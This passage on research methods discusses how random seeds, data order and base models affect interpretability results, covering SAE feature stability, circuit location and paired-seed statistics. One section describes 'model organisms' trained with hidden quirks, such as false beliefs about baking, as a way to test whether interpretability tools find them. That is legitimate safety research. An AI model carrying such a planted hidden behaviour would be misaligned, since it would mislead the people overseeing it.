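The standard error is the square root of this variance. If raters mark each neuron as clear or not, and about 36% are clear, σ(unit) is √(0.36 × 0.64) = 0.48. Take σ(seed) to be 0.04, so that a model's true share of clear neurons typically lies about 4 percentage points from its architecture's average. The standard errors are then:

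| Models per architecture | Units per model | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 0.104 |
| 1 | 300 | 0.069 |
| 1 | 6,000 | 0.057 |
| 5 | 12 | 0.091 |
| 5 | 60 | 0.047 |
| 5 | 600 | 0.028 |

With one model of each architecture, rating 100 times as many neurons only reduces the error from 0.104 to 0.057, because *U* does not affect the seed term. Five models with 60 neurons each give a smaller error than one model with 6,000, with a twentieth of the ratings. But spreading the original 60 ratings over five models reduces the error very little, because most of it then comes from sampling neurons.

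The best balance depends on cost. If training a model costs as much as scoring *R* units, the most precise design for a given budget scores

*U* = (σ(unit) / σ(seed)) × √*R*

units per model. With the values above and *R* = 2,500, that is 12 × 50 = 600.

Researchers can estimate σ(seed) by training several copies of one architecture with different random seeds. The spread of the copies' measured scores includes error from sampling units, so researchers have to subtract the variance of that error. If the scores of five models have a standard deviation of 0.045, and each score averages 600 units with a standard deviation of 0.48, the estimate is √(0.045² − 0.48²/600), or about 0.04. An estimate from five models is rough, though.

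The formula doesn't account for error from the interpretability tool or the judge. If researchers train a new SAE for each model, the SAE's randomness becomes part of the measured seed variation, and its effect on the average shrinks as they add models. A judge who favors one architecture is a more serious problem because adding seeds doesn't remove that bias. In the SoLU experiment, for example, the gap was about twice as large for the strictest rater as for the other two.

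### Standard errors for the SoLU ratings

The SoLU experiment had only one pair of models at each size, with 60 rated neurons in each model. If *p* is the share of neurons rated clear, its binomial variance is *p*(1 − *p*)/60. For the typical result of 60% against 35%, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.60 × 0.40/60 + 0.35 × 0.65/60) = 0.088

so the gap of 25 points is about 2.8 standard errors. At 64 layers, the gap between 42% and 33% is about one standard error, which is well within the range of chance.

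Neither figure includes seed variation. If σ(seed) were 0.04, the larger gap would fall to about 2.4 standard errors and the smaller one to about 0.9.

The gap was about 25 points at four sizes, from 1 to 40 layers, which is stronger evidence for SoLU than a gap at a single size. Each size required new training runs, so the four pairs partly replicate the comparison over starting weights. If the true benefit is the same at all four sizes and σ(seed) is 0.04, the average gap has a standard error of about 0.052 and is nearly five standard errors from zero.

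The same calculation casts doubt on the apparent decline at 64 layers. The gap there was 16 points smaller than at the other sizes, but this difference has a standard error of about 10 points from the sampling of neurons alone, or 12 with seed variation. SoLU may therefore help just as much at 64 layers, and the decline may need no explanation beyond noise. Training another pair of 50-billion-parameter models would be very expensive, but rating 600 neurons in each existing model would at least remove most of the sampling error.

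### How much results change with the seed

The value of 0.04 is an illustration, and the real spread depends on what researchers measure. Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, found that changing the seed can completely change the result on one measure. They studied vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and carry a list of activations for each one. A common method applies the model's final classification step to every patch, producing a map of where the model seems to detect an object such as an elephant. The map is *aligned* if the elephant's patches score higher on average than the background, and *inverted* if they score lower. Schaffer and colleagues call a model aligned if at least two-thirds of its maps are aligned, inverted if fewer than one-third are, and unexplainable in between.

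Schaffer and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial images under 147 configurations, with three seeds for each. In one configuration, the three seeds produced an aligned model, an inverted model and an unexplainable one. Models trained on the same task performed similarly, so a researcher who trained only one could have reached any of the three conclusions. The team chose this case to show what can happen. Most configurations tended strongly toward one pattern, and which pattern it was depended largely on how much the object's variance differed from the background's.

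Matching loss doesn't solve this problem. Schaffer and colleagues proved that a toy transformer can implement the best possible classifier in infinitely many ways. One adjustable number, α, scales the information that the attention layer passes on. The model's outputs are identical for every positive α and every α of −1 or below, but its maps are aligned on average when α is positive and inverted when α is −1 or below. The training loss is the same in both cases, so other influences, including the random start, can determine which one training produces.

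In the same study's results for released models, 92.2% of maps were aligned for DeiT-B/16, a vision transformer, but only 1.4% for the smaller DeiT-S/16. One model of each size is not enough to tell whether the size or the seed caused the difference.

The location of a circuit can also depend on the seed. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) trained a 51-million-parameter language model six times on children's stories, some of which included a secret code that the model had to recall later. All six models learned to retrieve the code, but Xu's method, which selects attention heads whose output becomes more varied during training, picked different heads in each. In one model, it picked four heads in the first layer, and removing them cut accuracy from 84% to 15%. Removing all 32 heads in that model's last two layers barely changed accuracy. In another model, removing four heads in the last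 two layers halved accuracy. That model also reached 66% accuracy on harder examples with longer gaps, compared with 33% for the first.

The number of heads was much more consistent, at four to six per model. A comparison of circuit sizes might therefore need fewer seeds than a claim about which layer contains the circuit. But this is weak evidence about size, because the number of heads depends partly on the cutoff Xu used to include heads in the circuit.

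Randomness in a control can be just as misleading, even without retraining. Xu also studied *induction*, the ability to continue a repeated pattern by predicting B after "A B … A". To test whether the heads identified as the induction circuit were special, Xu removed randomly chosen heads from the same layers instead. In Pythia 1B, removing one random set raised accuracy from 4% to 36%. With eight other random sets, accuracy averaged 8% and ranged from 0.65% to 28%. Someone who saw only the first result might have concluded that these layers contain heads that strongly suppress induction. Xu found no consistent mechanism behind the increase.

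The standard deviation across the eight extra choices also differed between models, from 0.4 percentage points in OLMo 1B to 3.5 in OLMoE and 8.2 in Pythia 1B. Xu recommends at least five random choices when a control has a large or unexpected effect. A single random choice can look reliable in one architecture and be very unreliable in another, so using several for both from the start is safer.

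### Stable scores within one base model

Data order seems to matter less, at least in one experiment on fine-tuning. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) studied *model organisms*, which are models that researchers train to have a hidden quirk so that they can test whether interpretability methods find it. The quirks were believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military contexts. The researchers trained each quirk into models in seven ways and adjusted the training so that the models showed it about equally often.

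The researchers repeated the training for the cake quirk with three data orders. Scores hardly changed for almost all training methods, and the exceptions varied much less across data orders than scores varied between methods. This suggests that data order didn't cause the differences between training methods. But the cake quirk was generally hard to detect, so many scores were low and had little room to vary. The repeated runs also all started from the same pretrained model, so they don't show how scores would vary if researchers retrained the whole model from new random weights.

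Changing the base model had a larger effect. For the Italian food quirk, two of the interpretability methods ranked the seven training methods similarly in OLMo2-1B and Gemma 3 1B, but for the cake quirk, the rankings differed substantially. A result that is stable across data orders may therefore not apply to another model. Szablewski and colleagues treat the difference between OLMo and Gemma as an effect of architecture, but the models also differ in training data and seed, and the study includes only one pretrained copy of each.

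### Runs that fail

Some seeds never produce a usable model. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) trained nine language models about the size of GPT-2 Small that differed only in their seed, and five converged. When a fixed sparse rotation of the activations was added halfway through the network, all nine converged. Oskin reports the convergence rate separately and averages other measurements over the converged runs.

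If an architecture fails on four of nine seeds and researchers replace the failed runs without reporting them, it will look as dependable as one that never fails. The surviving runs may also be unusual in ways that affect interpretability. Loss alone can't identify every failure, because a model can have an ordinary loss even when its activations have collapsed into a few directions. Oskin therefore also checks how many directions each model uses. A plan can set such criteria before training, so that nobody discards a run for a disappointing interpretability score.

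Comparing convergence rates also requires many seeds. If the two designs were equally reliable and 14 of the 18 runs converged, all four failures would fall in the same group about 8% of the time. Convergence in nine of nine runs for one design and five of nine for the other is therefore suggestive but not conclusive.

Results varied even among the five successful models. In one test, Oskin rotated the information that attention moves between tokens toward the directions the model uses to predict words. On average, this did 64 times as much damage as a random rotation of the same size, but the ratio ranged from 38 to 82. The qualitative finding held in all five models, although a single model could have given a figure far from the average.

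### Which SAE features reappear

When a score depends on an SAE, researchers can check whether retraining the SAE produces the same features. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, of which 64 were active at a time. Only the SAEs' starting weights differed. Two features counted as a match if their output directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. A feature's *stability* is the share of the other 95 SAEs that contain a match for it.

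About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Unstable features fired less often and tended to respond to surface patterns. Their automated descriptions mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable features, whose descriptions more often mentioned phrases. Unstable features also mattered less to the SAE's reconstruction, which became only slightly worse without them, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as stable features to compensate for their rarer firing.

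As a group, the unstable features occupied similar regions of activation space in every SAE, so they aren't just noise. When several features lie in one plane, many different sets of directions can describe that plane, so two SAEs may find the same plane but divide it differently. The researchers tested this idea with 100 artificial features, 20 of which shared a plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time, while features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Shared planes are therefore enough to cause instability, but they may not cause all of it in GPT-2.

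Unlike description scores, stability clearly separated the trained GPT-2 from one with random weights. Most features in the random-weight model were unstable across a wide range of matching thresholds. Reporting stability alongside description scores would therefore make it harder for an architecture to score well only because of structure present before training.

Stability measurements have their own artifacts because they depend heavily on the SAE. Allowing 80 active features instead of 32 raised the share of unstable features from 5% to 12%. An older SAE design had almost no unstable features but reconstructed the activations less accurately. A comparison of architectures would have to match these settings and probably the relative depth of the layer, since instability usually decreased in later layers of GPT-2 and Gemma 2.

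All 96 SAEs were also trained on the same trained copy of GPT-2, so they can't show which features would reappear if someone retrained GPT-2. Comparing output directions wouldn't answer that question, because Oskin found that two models trained from different seeds represented concepts in nearly perpendicular directions, even after the directions they used to predict words were aligned. Researchers would instead have to match features by whether they fire on the same text.

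A method that gives the same answer every time isn't necessarily right. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split a small language model's weights into simple parts and compared the parts between seeds by averaging each part's cosine similarity to its best match in another run. The average was about 0.5, compared with 0.13 for untrained parts. Transcoders, which imitate a layer using sparse features, scored 0.81 when trained to reproduce the layer's output but 0.44 when trained to preserve the model's final predictions.

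The training goal had a large effect on consistency even though the network was the same. Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much weight to give these figures, because a network may have many equally good decompositions. They consider it more important that a decomposition reflects how the network computes. When comparing architectures, low consistency means the score may depend on the run, but features can be consistent without being real.

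### Paired seeds

Researchers can reduce the effect of luck by giving both architectures the same starting weights and data order within each seed, then analyzing the difference in scores for each pair. If an unusually good data order raises both scores, the shared gain cancels out. When both scores have the same seed variance and a correlation of ρ within pairs, the seed term in the variance formula becomes 2σ²(seed)(1 − ρ)/*S*.

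Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *Geometry-Guided Layerwise FFN Width Allocation in Transformers*, used paired seeds to compare ways of dividing neurons among a language model's layers. They measured loss rather than interpretability, but the statistics are the same. Over five pairs of 440-million-parameter models, the mean loss was 3.449 (standard deviation 0.022) when every layer had the same width and 3.430 (standard deviation 0.023) with their best alternative. Mudarisov and colleagues point out that these figures aren't enough to tell whether the difference of 0.019 is reliable, because they don't include the correlation between paired runs.

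The missing correlation makes a large difference:

| Correlation within pairs | Standard error | 95% interval for the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.014 | −0.021 to 0.059 |
| 0.9 | 0.0045 | 0.006 to 0.032 |

The same means and standard deviations can therefore occur with either a clear improvement or no reliable improvement. Papers that use paired seeds need to report the difference for each pair, or at least the standard deviation of those differences.

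Pairing is easiest when the architectures have layers of the same shape. A SoLU model and a conventional one can start from identical weights, since only the activation function and a LayerNorm differ. A dense network and a mixture-of-experts model can't, although both can be trained on the data in the same order. It is unclear whether interpretability scores are correlated within pairs. Even if they are, pairing can't reduce the error from sampling units. In the earlier example with five models and 60 units each, a correlation of 0.5 would lower the standard error only from 0.047 to 0.043.

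### Intervals from three or five runs

The simplest valid analysis reduces each model to one average score and compares those averages, so that thousands of neurons don't make the sample look larger than it is. But with so few scores, the usual interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average is too narrow, because the standard deviation is itself uncertain. For paired differences, a 95% interval needs a multiplier of 4.30 with three pairs and 2.78 with five. If the differences are normally distributed, using 1.96 with three pairs gives an interval that contains the true value only about 81% of the time. Mudarisov and colleagues use 1.96 for their three-seed experiments but describe the intervals as exploratory.

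Counting how many pairs each design wins shows the limits of small samples without assuming a normal distribution. If architecture makes no difference, each pair is equally likely to favor either design. The chance that all pairs favor the same design is then 25% with three pairs, 6% with five and 3% with six. Three wins out of three is therefore weak evidence unless the gaps are also large compared with their spread.

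A small number of runs can also miss rare failures or outliers. Oskin cites a seed study that found outliers in about one run in five for models with 410 million parameters. At that rate, three runs would include no outlier about half the time, and researchers could easily underestimate how variable the architecture is. Plotting every model's score is more informative than a mean and an error bar, especially if one seed differs sharply from the rest.

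### When only one large model is possible

Researchers often can't afford a second run at the largest sizes, but they can train several seeds of each architecture at smaller sizes and use the spread to judge the gap between the large models. If σ(seed) is 0.04, two single models would have to differ by about 0.11, or 11 points, for the gap to be significant at the 5% level, no matter how many units researchers measure. A gap of 25 points would be significant, but a gap of 9 would not. This assumes that the spread stays about the same as models grow, which researchers can partly check by measuring it at two or three small sizes.

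Training one pair at each of several sizes helps too, as it did with SoLU. A consistent gap across independent runs is unlikely to come from one lucky seed, but a change in the gap at the largest size could come from either scale or chance. If the main question is whether the architecture helps at all, five pairs of medium-sized models may be a better use of the budget than one large pair.

Researchers can still repeat every step that doesn't require retraining the large models, including SAE training, the circuit search, the choice of units, the random controls and the judging. They can also restart training from a shared checkpoint with different data orders, although this leaves out variation from the starting weights. Without an estimate of seed variation, the evidence supports conclusions only about the two trained models, not their architectures.
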